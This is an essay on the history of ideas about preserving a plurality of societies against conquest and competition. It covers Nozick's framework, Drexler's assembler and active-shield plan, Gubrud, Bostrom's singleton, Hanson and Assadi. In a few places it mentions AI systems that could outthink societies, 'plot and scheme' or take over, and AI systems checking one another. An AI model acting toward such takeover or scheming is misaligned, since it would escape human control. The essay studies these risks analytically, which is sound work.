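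To prevent conquest, the authority must be able to defeat the strongest community and any alliance likely to form against it. A modest army would be enough if the communities had only rifles. If one of them could build nuclear weapons in secret, the authority would also need inspectors everywhere, and the negotiators of 1946 could not agree on how to arrange inspections. The more destructive the technology, the closer the authority comes to the unified world order that pluralists hoped to avoid. Communities could try to protect one another through alliances instead, but an alliance able to stop every conqueror would be as hard to control as the authority.

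Whoever enforces the right to leave a community must judge when that right applies and what property a person may take. Nozick mentions a member whose community paid for his education in return for a promise to work there, another who would abandon family obligations, and a third who wants to leave before he can be punished for an offence. Bader points out a conflict between Nozick's theory of rights, which allows a community to hold a member to a contract to stay, and his argument from utopia, which requires that anyone who comes to prefer another community be able to leave. If the contract takes priority, the body that protects the right to leave could have to return people who left in breach of one.

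The political theorist Chandran Kukathas, in *E pluribus plurum* (2012), thinks that no state could enforce the framework without spoiling the result. Mark Friedman summarises his argument and replies to it in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, published by Natural Rights Libertarian. The enforcer would have to raise taxes, which could destroy communities that produce little surplus, and it would have to decide how easy leaving should be. "The state will never be merely a framework", Kukathas writes, and he would prefer anarchy. Friedman answers that Nozick only had to show that an ideal minimal state is consistent with the framework, and adds that actual anarchies have been violent and chaotic. That is a fair defence of Nozick's theory, but it does not help anyone who has to decide how much power to give a real enforcer. Kukathas makes a strong case that an enforcer could not be neutral,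 but a much weaker one for having no enforcer, since anarchy offers no reliable protection against a conqueror.

### Children who know of nowhere else

Adults may choose to live in a strict religious community that admits no outside books, broadcasts or teachers, but their children have not made that choice. Nozick says that someone must ensure that children learn about the range of alternatives. He acknowledges that a community might think it important that its young never hear of the sexually free community a hundred miles away, but he does not resolve the conflict.

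At a minimum, the enforcer could help anyone who asks to leave. But a girl of sixteen who has never heard of another community will not ask. So the enforcer might send a visitor once a year to tell the children what else exists, which would require a right of entry that the parents cannot refuse. The parents could still teach that the visitor lies and that outsiders are wicked. The enforcer could then require regular lessons, but it would have to write a syllabus and decide what counts as a fair account of the parents' religion. Some communities would probably not survive these lessons. The enforcer could go further and take children away from parents who undermine them. Each step makes the right to leave more real but also gives the enforcer more influence over how people grow up.

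The argument from utopia gives no guidance on where to stop. Bader notes that, under this argument, a community is ideal if its members want no other, even if somebody brainwashed them into wanting it. Nozick banned such manipulation from his imaginary worlds, but he could hardly ban it in families, because all parents shape what their children want. An enforcer therefore needs some standard of a decent upbringing, and any such standard will favour some ways of life over others. A short compulsory course and a guaranteed way to leave seem a reasonable minimum, though even these require officials in every community.

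### Scott Alexander's Archipelago

The blogger Scott Alexander gave roughly these powers to an enforcer called UniGov in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (Slate Star Codex, 2014). In the essay, a wizard reveals a chain of uninhabited islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians, lesbian separatists, strict capitalists and people who want to avoid doughnuts all found communities with their own charters. UniGov, a united government, has an army to stop invasions, prevents pollution that harms other islands, and lets each community decide how much information to accept from outside.

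A child who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy and get a free ticket out. If the community tries to stop her, UniGov burns its city. Every child has to take a class, taught by a UniGov representative, about the other communities and how to reach them. The capital accepts anyone, so everyone who leaves has a place to go.

UniGov has an army, embassies, an environmental regulator, strict laws on child-rearing and a compulsory class, although Alexander says it does very little. It also taxes people extra if they use one community's expensive schools and then move somewhere cheaper. Two of its rules conflict, because a community may shut out any information it likes but must let UniGov teach its children. Alexander resolves the conflict in favour of the children, which is defensible, but it makes UniGov the final judge of what they must know.

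Alexander does not offer the scheme as a practical plan. The real world has no empty archipelago, and people seldom leave even when they can. Americans can move freely among fifty states with different taxes, schools and gun laws, yet few move for political reasons, because they have jobs, friends and families where they are. Alexander also cites the Jews who left Eastern Europe for America and the black Americans who left the South. His examples suggest that the freedom to leave protects people better against severe oppression than against ordinary bad government.

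### Takeover or enclosure after advanced AI

Ramsahoye (2026), in *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?*, asks whether Nozick's framework could survive advanced AI. He classifies possible worlds by how well communities preserve their cultures over time and how easily people and ideas cross their borders. He hopes for strong cultures with fairly open borders, an order he places between MacAskill's viatopia and a much later synthesis of all cultures. If cultures are weak and borders open, one culture may replace the rest. If cultures are strong and borders closed, each society becomes a world that nobody can leave. Weak cultures behind closed borders would stagnate, perhaps permanently.

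AI could lead either to one set of values taking over the world or to societies closing themselves off. A state that won an AI race might impose its language and values on everyone, or personalized propaganda might spread one set of beliefs without a conquest. Fearing this, governments might use AI to screen every incoming message. Ramsahoye suggests that they could eventually create citizens who never want to leave, which Nozick had to rule out in his imaginary worlds.

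In a section of the paper, Aaron Aggarwal calls the resulting dilemma the symmetry problem. Closed borders and filtered information protect a community from takeover, but they also trap its members and keep out moral criticism. Opening the borders lets members leave but exposes the community to takeover. Aggarwal thinks a safe middle course exists only if defences can be selective, and considers it an open empirical question whether they can be.

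Better technology might not be enough, because people will disagree about what to block. A foreign broadcast that parents regard as an attack on their culture may be a doubting teenager's only news of the outside world. If the community controls the filter, it can cut its members off from outside information, and if a global body controls it, that body decides what everyone may hear. Letting each adult choose would protect dissenters, but a community could no longer count on keeping its culture intact.

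Good defences would also protect cruel regimes. Ramsahoye wants a democratic world federation to guarantee that people can leave any society and enter others. He would rely on voluntary cooperation where possible, but if a regime trapped its people, he would allow "non-violent, strategically targeted interventions" to dismantle it. If cultural attack proves easier than defence, he thinks the order would have to exclude expansionist cultures, or even eliminate them. A federation able to do that could itself carry out the takeover it exists to prevent. It is also hard to see how an intervention could stay non-violent against a government that uses AI to guard every border and read every message.

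## Drexler's goal of a diverse future, 1986 to 1991

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer K. Eric Drexler combined the atomic scientists' focus on weapons with Nozick's focus on variety among societies. He expected new technologies more dangerous than the atomic bomb, and he hoped that humanity would survive them as many different societies.

Drexler's best-known idea is the assembler, an imagined molecule-sized machine that would follow a program to place atoms one by one. Ribosomes in living cells do something similar when they build proteins from instructions in RNA, but an assembler could make almost anything from common materials. It could also copy itself, so a handful of assemblers could become abundant within days. Drexler also expected advanced AI, which would speed up the design work.

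### Threats to life and liberty

Self-copying machines could do enormous damage by accident. Artificial "plants" with leaves no more efficient than the solar cells of the 1980s could crowd out real plants and cover the Earth with inedible foliage. Tough artificial bacteria that ate almost anything could blow about like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust in days. Enthusiasts called this the gray goo problem. Drexler points out that a single speck made of ordinary elements might be enough to end all life, while destroying the world with bombs would take large amounts of exotic hardware and rare isotopes. The plans of 1946 had relied on control of uranium, but assemblers would not need any material that scarce.

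Drexler thought that AI systems working together might outthink whole societies and, depending on their goals, gather enough knowledge and power to displace people. In a note, he added that a machine that could pass as human in conversation would have to be able to "plot and scheme".

He also feared what governments would do with assemblers and AI. A state could fill homes and streets with tiny listening devices, use software to follow every conversation, and cheaply drug or alter whole populations. Even the most ruthless police have no use for a bomb, because it can only blast things.

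A state with the technology might also stop needing its people. Drexler argued that states had always depended on human labour, and that genocide had been expensive and troublesome to organize. Robots could replace workers, soldiers, administrators and even leaders. In a country whose citizens control the government, that might only mean that nobody had to pay taxes or work as a bureaucrat. But a state built to exploit people would no longer need them, and he thought it would probably kill them rather than enslave them. He concluded that no oppressive state could be allowed to get the technology first.

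### "Many worlds, or none"

In the last chapter of the book, Drexler considered what to aim for if humanity survives. He wanted an open future of "liberty, diversity, and peace", because people with very different dreams could all support it and would therefore cooperate more easily. He also doubted that any detailed goal chosen "so near the dawn of intelligence" would be worthy of what later generations could achieve.

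He wrote that the 1946 slogan "one world, or none" was a recipe for disaster if it meant imposing one social system on hostile nuclear powers. The real choice seemed to him to be "many worlds, or none", provided that new kinds of defence could keep the peace.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants a uniform world, but few of the atomic scientists wanted one. Einstein came to favour a world government limited to security, which could leave people's ways of life alone. Drexler's plan also puts one group in charge of security, at least for a time. The "many worlds" of his slogan are societies with different ways of life, but they might not be independent powers.

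Drexler admitted that the power-hungry, "intolerant idealists" and a few people who hate humanity would oppose an open future, but he expected most disputes to be about facts. That seems optimistic, because someone can believe that everyone should live under one religion or economic system without being mistaken about any fact. Such a person might still prefer a diverse world to the risk of living under somebody else's system, which makes diversity a plausible compromise even among people who do not value it for its own sake.

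### Seven strategies that fail alone

The obvious response to such dangers is to stop the research. Chapter 12 goes through the ways of doing that, and then the alternatives.

Drexler argued that if individual scientists refused to work on assemblers and AI, others would carry on without them. Campaigners could persuade a city, a country or even an alliance to ban the work, but only where the public has power, so their greatest possible victory would hand the lead to a more repressive state. He saw some sense in giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally, because bombs cannot occupy a country or put down guerrillas, but a state with assemblers and AI could rule or exterminate "even a nation of Gandhis".

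A worldwide ban seemed more promising, but Drexler thought it would fail for two reasons. First, negotiators would not know where to draw the line. Nuclear weapons require particular isotopes of rare metals, but ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology, and ordinary computing to AI, through small steps that each bring medical, military or commercial benefits. Second, inspectors would have little to look for, because replicators, unlike reactors, are microscopic and software is intangible. In the long run, a ban would have to cover every hacker in a basement.

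If agreement failed, one power might try to enforce a ban on everyone, much as Russell had wanted the United States to do with the bomb. It would have to conquer and occupy rivals armed with nuclear weapons. In a note, Drexler considers an occupation that controlled only research laboratories, and concludes that it would take about as much coercion as conquest. The conqueror would then have to suppress its own research and watch the whole world forever. If its surveillance ever lapsed, someone could develop a weapon when nobody had been free to work on defences. This is his best argument against any suppression, because it shows how a ban that works for decades could make its eventual failure worse.

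The opposite course was an all-out effort by the democracies alone. It would involve too many people for too many years to stay secret. Soviet analysts would suspect a decisive weapon, perhaps one based on programmable "germs", and the Soviet Union might attack while it still could.

A balance of power had kept some measure of peace for four decades, but in that period a country could fall several years behind in technology and still defend itself. Drexler thought that with fast replicators or advanced AI, falling a single day behind could be fatal.

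Drexler took joint development with the Soviet bloc seriously. In arms control, each side tries to hinder the other, and both haggle over the meaning of words. Engineers on a joint project share a goal and the language of mathematics and diagrams, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already flown a space mission together in the 1970s. Verifying a ban would require constant access to each other's laboratories, so full cooperation would hardly be more intrusive. But equal strength does not guarantee stability. If two evenly matched gunmen have drawn their weapons, whoever shoots first wins. A Soviet-American partnership would also do nothing about other countries, hobbyists or accidents.

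Much of this reasoning assumes that somebody will build the technology fairly soon, whatever anyone else does. The introduction to *Nanotechnology Critique*, an article by the journalist Simson Garfinkel (1990) challenging the technical case for assemblers, noted that public debate had so far taken their arrival for granted. The breakthrough did not come in the following decades. *Drexler's Nanotech Forecast*, a later attempt to explain why, suggests that Drexler had wrongly assumed that some government could still run a project like the Manhattan Project or the Apollo program. Rivalry between states, then, does not guarantee that anyone will pursue a technology with great military promise. This weakens the claim that restraint is futile, though it is not evidence that a ban would hold against a government determined to break it.

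### A lead for the democracies

Drexler thought that parts of these strategies could work together if they all aimed to develop a defence before the danger got loose. He called whoever developed assemblers first the "leading force", and expected it to be an organization controlled by one or more governments. In 1986 he believed that the democracies together were ahead in software and biotechnology and could stay ahead.

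They needed a comfortable lead, because people who fear losing a race take risks. They also had to look harmless, so Drexler wanted them to run the work through open and stable institutions, offer the Soviet Union a part in it, and avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory. A rival that felt secure at home would have little to gain by attacking.

Drexler still expected a dangerous period, because a destructive replicator would be far easier to design than a system that could stop it, just as a bacterium is far simpler than an immune system. During this time the leading force would have to contain the technology. It could build replicators that stopped after a fixed number of copies or needed a synthetic "vitamin" found only in the laboratory. The public would get limited assemblers, which could make houses, cars or computers but nothing outside their programs. Drexler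 hoped that cheap goods for everyone would reduce both the moral pressure to release the full technology and the temptation to steal it.

Scientists would need more freedom, so Drexler designed a sealed laboratory the size of a thumb. A user would plug it into a computer and direct the assemblers in a workspace no wider than a human hair. Layers of sensors and a shell of diamond composite would surround the workspace, and any attempt to break in or out would set off a charge hot enough to destroy everything inside. Only information could leave. After a public safety review, limited assemblers could make the useful inventions for everyone.

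The leading force might also lock away or destroy the records of how it had made the first assemblers. Drexler expected all these measures only to delay independent development. He thought that preventing it indefinitely would take universal policing on a totalitarian scale, which he called "a cure roughly as dangerous as the disease". The sealed laboratories might even help a rival because, as Drexler conceded in a note, people could use them to design machines that make assemblers, including machines that anyone could build without already having an assembler.

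### Active shields

Drexler proposed using the time gained to develop what he called active shields, automated defences designed to protect without threatening anyone. A shield against replicators might consist of tiny machines that patrol the environment as white blood cells patrol the body. Engineers and hobbyists would compete to build attackers and defenders inside sealed laboratories, and the best defences would go on to larger tests in Earthlike environments in space.

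He explained the political idea with an example from the missile age. Suppose satellites could detect a launch, determine whether it was a massive first strike, and shoot the missiles down. If the system fired only at huge waves of missiles, could not tell one side's from the other's, and was not under generals' daily control, nobody could use it to attack or to blockade space. It would give each side some protection from the other, as a mountain range does.

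Other countries would want proof that a shield was harmless, and in a note Drexler explains how they might get it without learning how to build the system. He distinguishes four kinds of knowledge about a device: what it cannot do, what it can do, what it is and how to make it. Someone who picks up a plastic box can soon tell that it does not fly or fire bullets. A demonstration may show that it works as a cordless telephone, and a look at the circuits would reveal how, but none of this teaches the person to manufacture one. Drexler thought that inspectors of a shield would mainly need the first two kinds of knowledge. Inspections would help, but they can only show that the present system is harmless, and its builders would still know how to make a different one.

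Whether such shields could work is uncertain. Drexler notes that living things have defended themselves against viruses and bacteria for around a billion years, and that defenders have the advantages of home ground, prepared positions and plentiful allies. The analogy with immune systems is encouraging but incomplete, because they often fail and life goes on only because other individuals survive, while a replicator that could consume the biosphere would have to succeed only once.

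Drexler relies on redundancy to make failure extremely unlikely. For example, a bridge might need five cables, each of which breaks about once a year and takes a day to replace. With six cables the bridge should last about ten years, and with ten cables more than ten million. But this holds only if the cables fail independently. An enemy who finds a flaw common to every copy of a shield can defeat all of them at once, so he also wants different teams to produce different designs.

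Drexler's most ambitious argument depends on AI. If automated engineers worked a million times faster than people, the leading force could do a million years' worth of design work in one year, perhaps enough to find a defence against every physically possible attack. But AI is itself dangerous, so this defence would depend on first making AI trustworthy. Drexler thought this was possible because an AI system could contain many parts that check one another, and only some AI systems would have to be reliable enough to help guard against the rest.

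### Room for separate societies

Drexler hoped to find in space the equivalent of the chain of empty islands that Scott Alexander's imaginary communities had. He calculated that the debris among the planets could supply a thousand times Earth's land area, and the whole solar system perhaps a million times. The Sun emits about a billion times as much power as reaches Earth. Assemblers would make spacecraft cheap, and settlers could build enclosed worlds as large as continents.

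People could live in almost any way they liked. Some might change their bodies beyond recognition, while others cured their warts and went fishing. A group could even return to a stone-age life, using engineered plants and animals to make it less harsh. Its members would need to understand the machinery inside these organisms no better than ancient villagers understood the biology of a goat. Modern industry ties people into a system that spans continents, but a small community with its own assemblers could provide for itself. Groups would be "free to fail" and could try again.

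Drexler estimated that unchecked population growth would exhaust the resources available in space within one or two thousand years. Settlers cannot travel faster than light, so the volume of space they can reach grows at most with the cube of time, whereas an unchecked population grows exponentially. Between the thousandth and the two-thousandth year of expansion, the reachable volume would grow eightfold, while a population growing at 1 per cent a year would multiply about 21,000 times.

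Separate societies therefore need rules about who owns what. If people could claim whatever they reached first, one person with a suitable replicator might claim everything. If an authority kept dividing resources equally, the groups that had the most children would absorb an ever larger share and eventually make everyone poor. Drexler preferred to divide space once, equally among all living people, and let them provide for their descendants from their own shares. He suggested holding this "Inheritance Day" on 12 April 2011, the fiftieth anniversary of the first human spaceflight.

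Drexler's scheme protects variety well, because a group that wants to stay small keeps its land whatever its neighbours do. But the boundaries need enforcement, and he relies on active shields for that. He calls running away a "brittle" defence, since replicators might cross the distance. Space would give societies room to differ, but their safety would still depend on whoever built and controlled the shields.

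### How the leading force could give up its dominance

Drexler admits that nobody could predict the result of an open-ended arms race between powers with assemblers. He expects the leading force to have an overwhelming advantage before such a race begins and, if the outcome is in doubt, to use it to "ensure that no opponents are allowed to catch up". Shields would then face only the weapons that people could build in secret inside the protected territory, not attacks backed by the resources of half a continent.

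This is hard to reconcile with Drexler's promise to leave every government in control of its own territory, because a rival's laboratories are on the rival's territory. He says himself that taking over just the laboratories of a hostile power would need nearly as much coercion as conquering it. Conquest, which he rejects in chapter 12 as unsafe, could therefore become an option again once the leading force has better weapons. He could answer that conquest was unsafe because the other side had nuclear arms, and that assemblers might make it possible to disarm an enemy without a war. But disarming an enemy this way would still be conquest, even if it were safer for the conqueror.

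On a gentler reading of the plan, the leading force might not need to stop anyone's research if it could develop technology as far as physical law allows. Fast AI engineers might discover those limits quickly. If defence still beats attack at the limits, a society with the best possible shield would be safe no matter who caught up later. The leading force could give such shields to everyone, which would end its dominance without leaving anybody exposed.

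If attack still beats defence when technology reaches its limits, no shield will ever be good enough, and the leading force would have to hold its rivals back forever. It would then be close to what Bostrom later called a singleton. Drexler's pluralism therefore depends on the offence-defence balance of machines that nobody has built. The leading force would also be in the best position to judge that balance, and leaders who wanted to keep their power could always claim that the shields weren't ready.

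Even in the favourable case, other societies would be independent only because the strongest power in history chose to allow it, at a time when nobody could force it to choose otherwise. American restraint during the atomic monopoly of the 1940s is a weak precedent, because the United States never had an overwhelming advantage.

### Checks and balances

Drexler knew he was accepting "a concentration of power greater than any in history", and he proposed to control it with the institutions of liberal democracy: representative government, free speech, due process, the rule of law and human rights, along with a free press, independent researchers and networks of activists. He regarded constitutional checks as another form of redundancy, in which different institutions catch one another's failures.

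As in the bridge example, courts, newspapers and legislatures make a government safer only if one can fail without the others failing too. A leading force with tireless surveillance and no need for human workers might be able to weaken all of them at once.

Drexler replies that democratic governments can already destroy continents and imprison or kill their own citizens, and that people can live with this because these governments are fairly tame. But his own account of oppressive states suggests that governments are tame partly because they have needed their citizens to work, pay taxes and fight. Assemblers and AI would remove that need in democracies as well, so laws and institutions would have to restrain governments without it.

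The checks also mostly protect citizens, since a foreigner cannot vote out the leading force and may not be able to take it to court. Drexler offers outsiders openness, inspection, a possible share in the work, and institutions whose aims have so much "built-in inertia" that even opponents might trust them. But openness conflicts with his advice to hide how the first assemblers were made, and inertia would reassure other countries only if they already liked the institutions' aims.

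Drexler worried more about laziness and incompetence than about evil, so he spent a chapter on settling technical disputes. The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz had proposed a procedure that Drexler calls a fact forum, in which advocates for each side question one another in public before a technically competent panel that both accept. In a trial at Berkeley, two scientists who disagreed about the health hazards of the Love Canal chemical dump agreed with the panel on eleven statements of fact. Such a forum could help a government find out whether a shield was safe. But it is designed to have no legal power, so it would be most useful to leaders who already wanted to do the right thing.

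### An arms race among friends

The 1986 plan treated the democracies as a single team, held together partly by a common enemy. By 1991 the Soviet threat was fading. That year Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit published *Unbounding the Future*. Its thirteenth chapter, the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, contains several scenarios for the arrival of nanotechnology.

In one scenario, everyone welcomes the technology without reservation, laboratories and hobby shops race ahead, and a military group builds a replicator that consumes everything. The chapter dismisses this as absurd because people had already published warnings. In another, the public in the democracies turns against nanotechnology and legislatures ban it, but only after researchers have published methods for making simple assemblers. Governments start secret programmes because they cannot be sure that others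 have not, and extremists join in. Eventually something destructive appears from a place that no democracy controls. This scenario expands the 1986 argument against local bans. The chapter supports it by citing how quickly nuclear weapons spread and the fact that a high-school student had already built a microscope of the kind that can image single atoms.

The third scenario is worse for Drexler's plan. Japan, isolated and on the defensive after years of trade disputes, builds the first machine that can position molecules. It has invited no foreign researchers and keeps its methods secret. A French laboratory soon succeeds by a different route, and Europe also keeps its methods secret to stay competitive. An American project with military funding follows a year later.

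None of these powers is especially hostile, and all have been at peace with one another for decades. But their military planners have to prepare for what others could do as well as what others intend to do. In war games, they find more and more ways a power with better technology could safely strike first. Defences look possible "in principle, but not in time". Commercial secrecy becomes military secrecy, and the Foresight Institute chapter ends with neither the negotiators nor the weapons designers clearly ahead.

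The story is invented, so it cannot show how likely such a race would be, but it does show how one could develop without any government intending harm. Each government acts on a reasonable fear, and its precautions give the others more to fear. The earlier plan depended on the democracies having a comfortable lead, which was supposed to make caution possible. If they split into three competing programmes, none of them has that lead, and each has a reason to cut short the slow work of testing shields. Good political institutions at home would not prevent this, because Japan, the European countries and the United States are all democracies in the story.

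A more hopeful scenario assumes different conditions before the breakthrough. In it, Europe, Japan and the United States have a large stake in one another's prosperity, and they maintain military cooperation partly to offset quarrels over trade. Their researchers already work across borders, in part because Japan wants closer ties. Joint development, which Drexler had judged insufficient with the Soviet Union, looks much easier among countries that have kept sharing their work.

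## The case for a singleton and the fear of permanent tyranny, 1997 to 2008

Drexler and his co-authors imagined an arms race among friendly democracies but did not say how it would end. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, expected such a race to end in war. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), he concluded that rivals armed with nanotechnology could not keep a stable peace and that the world would eventually need a single security system. Over the next decade, other writers extended his worry about competition beyond weapons to evolution and the settlement of space, while the economist Bryan Caplan warned that an authority strong enough to end the competition might be worse than the competition itself.

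### Why an armed peace might not hold

Cold War strategists used two tests to judge whether a confrontation was stable. An arms race is stable if neither side gains much by surging ahead, because the other can match it in time. A crisis is stable if neither side gains much by striking first. Gubrud thought a confrontation between powers with assemblers would fail both tests.

Self-copying machines might double in number every fifteen minutes or so. At that rate, a country that noticed a rival's build-up an hour late would face an arsenal 16 times the size of its own, and one that noticed two hours late would face an arsenal 256 times the size. The gap would narrow once both sides ran short of raw materials, perhaps within a day, but Gubrud thought that an advantage of a few to one might be enough for a successful surprise attack, so no country could safely wait to see what a rival was doing.

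During the Cold War, submarines could hide in the ocean, so neither superpower could hope to destroy all the other's missiles at once. Gubrud expected vast numbers of tiny sensors to make such hiding places unsafe. The two sides' machines would mingle throughout the oceans and in orbit, and a commander could order an attack everywhere at the same instant. The victim might have programmed its forces to fire back, but a warning cannot travel faster than light. Adding weapons for safety would put each machine closer to its nearest enemy, which would leave less time for a warning to arrive and make a surprise attack more tempting.

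Nuclear weapons might still keep the peace. Gubrud thought that deep shelters, cheap interceptors and insect-sized saboteurs could eventually make a small arsenal less effective, but that a threatened country could build more warheads, conceivably millions. He admitted that so much destructive power ought to deter anyone, and his only doubt was whether commanders would stay calm. He makes a good case that the peace would be fragile, but his conclusion that "deterrence will become obsolete" is firmer than his analysis supports.

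Gubrud also doubted that anyone would get the comfortable lead that Drexler's plan needed. A country that spent enough to pull ahead would have at most a few years to decide whether to impose its own order, and a democracy would probably not dare to attack a large power that had not provoked it. Several states would therefore have the technology at about the same time. He expected advanced AI to create much the same danger even without assemblers, since a fully automated arms industry could also copy its own factories, though more slowly.

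### A security system that stops short of a government

Gubrud proposed "an integrated international security system, in effect a single global regime". He distinguished this from a world government, which he feared could become a global tyranny. Nations would create the system by mutual agreement, and each would keep its own laws and customs within its territory.

As early steps, he proposed a treaty against weapons in orbit, an agreement on who owns the resources of space and the oceans before anyone can exploit them, and monitoring equipment that countries would place on one another's soil. They would use it to look for mass production of arms, which is much harder to hide than the small-scale research that Drexler thought no inspector could find. But if a build-up takes only a day, as Gubrud feared, monitoring can confirm only that it has not started yet.

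Gubrud does not settle who would command the system's forces. He wrote that separate armed forces within reach of each other contain the germ of a war, even when nobody bears any ill will. That danger remains if nations keep their own forces, but if the forces merge, members keep their local laws only as long as the merged force respects them. Gubrud's system may be able to do whatever a world government could, even though its founders intend something different.

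### Four problems for a singleton to solve

Bostrom cited Gubrud's paper in *What is a Singleton?* Bostrom had been using the word "singleton" for some years. In a November 1998 mailing-list message, he explained that the idea had more to do with global efficiency than with a single mind being in charge. By 2005 he had also listed problems that a single top authority could solve but many independent powers might not.

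The first problem is arms races, which are costly even if no war follows. The second is that one state, group or person might gain a decisive technological advantage and use it to harm everyone else or take most of the world's resources. The winner might itself become a singleton, so Bostrom is partly recommending that people create a fair singleton early to protect against an unfair one later. This works only if people can build the fair one in time and it stays fair. The other two problems are a wasteful race to colonize space and evolution towards beings whose lives are not worth living.

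Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. He extrapolated from the historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, states and international organizations. Surveillance and reliable lie detection could help a singleton form, though cryptography might hinder one that relied on central control. A catastrophe could also build support for one, as the world wars did for the League of Nations and the United Nations.

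In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Assadi gives a reason for caution about this trend. No state has ever ruled the whole world, so there have always been competing powers. Even a world government that lasted a million years before breaking up would have ruled for only a tiny part of the time that Earth can support life.

### How competition could remove what people value

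Bostrom set out the evolutionary problem, the least familiar of the four, in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He challenged the assumption that evolution leads to better forms of life, and imagined a future in which minds run as software that people can copy and edit.

In one scenario, minds hand over more and more of their functions to standard modules that perform them better. Eventually nothing is left that anyone would recognize as a person, and perhaps nothing conscious. The economy still produces complex technology, but nobody is there to benefit. In the other scenario, the workers may still be conscious, but they no longer care about humour, music, friendship or play. A mind that wants only to work can earn more, and so pay for more copies of itself, than one that spends time on leisure.

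Either result could come about without anyone wanting it, because employers hire cheaper workers, and a mind that refuses the edits earns less and leaves fewer copies. A single country could forbid the practice but would fall behind countries that allowed it. A singleton could change which traits help a lineage multiply, for instance by taxing minds that had given up consciousness and subsidizing those that kept it.

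Bostrom's argument needs only the possibility that consciousness and play do not make a mind better at its work. If they do, selection will preserve them. Human beings evolved their capacities for pleasure and friendship under competition, presumably because those capacities helped. Because the argument rests on a possibility, the danger is hard to estimate, and an unanswered question about the usefulness of consciousness would be an odd basis for a world government. A government could wait to act until people began making minds without these traits, provided such minds did not multiply too fast to stop.

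### Hanson's race across space

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Robin Hanson, 1998) models the space race mathematically. Hanson wanted to replace astronomers' guesses about alien societies with economics. In his model, colonists send "seeds", which may be as small as a grain of pollen, to "oases" such as stars. Many seeds die on the way, but one that lands on an unoccupied oasis gathers resources and launches new seeds. Whoever arrives first keeps the oasis, since Hanson thought property rights would be very hard to enforce against travellers moving at a good fraction of the speed of light.

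Let *R* be the resources a colony has for seeds, *C* the resources each seed requires, and *A* the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the journey. Each colony then produces *R*/(*C* × *A*) surviving seeds. Staying longer at an oasis raises *R*, while flying faster raises *C* and *A*.

Suppose a colony at the frontier can launch 1,000 seeds and one in a hundred survives, founding ten new colonies. A rival lineage could leave earlier with fewer seeds, or fly faster and lose more of them. As long as more than one seed per colony survives on average, that lineage still grows, and it pulls ahead of the others. Another lineage can then outrun it in the same way. The process stops only when an average of one seed survives from each colony. By then the colonists at the frontier have turned everything they could spare into speed, and those who kept something back for art or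 comfort have fallen behind.

Hanson compared the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. In a plain-language version, *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), he put at least a 5 per cent chance on his assumptions applying well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants in a million years. His colonists live close to subsistence, as most wild animals and most humans in history have, but he did not offer this picture as a warning and thought they could still find "value, nobility, and happiness" in such a life.

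His 2008 account also weakens the case for despair. Colonists who stay behind put their lineage at little disadvantage in the race, and even a moderately developed oasis can defend itself with far fewer resources than a conqueror would need. If a few settlers remain, lively societies of almost any kind could fill the regions the frontier has passed, which would eventually make up most of the settled universe. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* had described these regions as mostly deserted, so how much is lost to the race depends heavily on whether a few colonists stay behind.

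*Space races*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, raises a different difficulty. Hanson's colonists make short hops, so selection acts over many generations. If settlers can travel very long distances in one journey, there will be few generations, and competition may not shape the settlers in the same way.

Hanson also explains that the race can still be stopped while the economy around Earth is growing or innovating quickly, because it can send later, better-equipped expeditions to overtake colonists who break the rules. Once growth slows and enough varied colonists have a long lead, the centre can no longer threaten them effectively. Any authority over space therefore has to be established before then, though not immediately.

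The authority might have to be very intrusive. Hanson imagines an extreme case in which a stable central government keeps nearly the same personality in every colonist for a million years, and every colonist works to prevent variation in their neighbours, their descendants and their own future selves. A rule about who owns which star would interfere much less with people's lives, but somebody would have to enforce it at the frontier.

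### Whether humanity will choose its future

Assadi generalizes from these cases to what he calls an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His historical example is farming, which spread without anyone deciding that it should and which nobody could have stopped. Farming fed more people from the same land than hunting and gathering did, so farmers outnumbered foragers and took their territory, even though early farmers were sicker and worse fed than foragers.

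He sees three things that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted. Independent powers could agree to restrain themselves. Or defence could become so strong that a society could ignore its competitors, as the Andaman Islanders could while farmers had no ships that could reach them. Groups might compete hard for a while and return to their own values once they were safe.

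People can sometimes restrain themselves without a ruler. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered places and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one place a day. The fishers watched one another, so they needed no outside police. States are harder to watch and have more to hide. Assadi mentions a proposal for rivals to jointly build robots that would enforce their treaties, but cites a 2015 programming contest about nuclear disarmament as a reason to distrust it. The winner wrote innocent-looking inspection code that would accept an object containing very little fissile material as a genuine warhead.

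He then combines the three safeguards in a formula. The probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Assadi does not supply the numbers. If someone gives each of the three safeguards an even chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. To get down to 1 per cent, that person would have to be about 78 per cent confident in each safeguard, or 99 per cent confident in one. Assadi also subtracts the futures in which humanity dies out or uncontrolled AI takes over first, so a 20 per cent chance of those would reduce the 12.5 per cent to 10 per cent. He concludes that it would be a serious mistake to rule out an evolutionary future.

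The product is a minimum only if we assume that an evolutionary future is certain when all three safeguards are missing. If it is only 60 per cent likely in that case, the result is 7.5 per cent instead of 12.5. The formula still does what Assadi wants, because anyone who dismisses the possibility of such a future must say which safeguard they are relying on.

A future that humanity did not choose could still be good. Competition produced much of the present world, including many good things, and Assadi leaves open how good a future shaped by competition would be. His definition of a chosen future also allows for bad ones. He counts humanity as having chosen its future if "some group of humans" once decided what goals to give the machines that run the world. That group could be a dictator and a few engineers, so a permanent tyranny would count as success by this definition, though Assadi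 himself warns that moving towards a world government raises the risk of such a tyranny.

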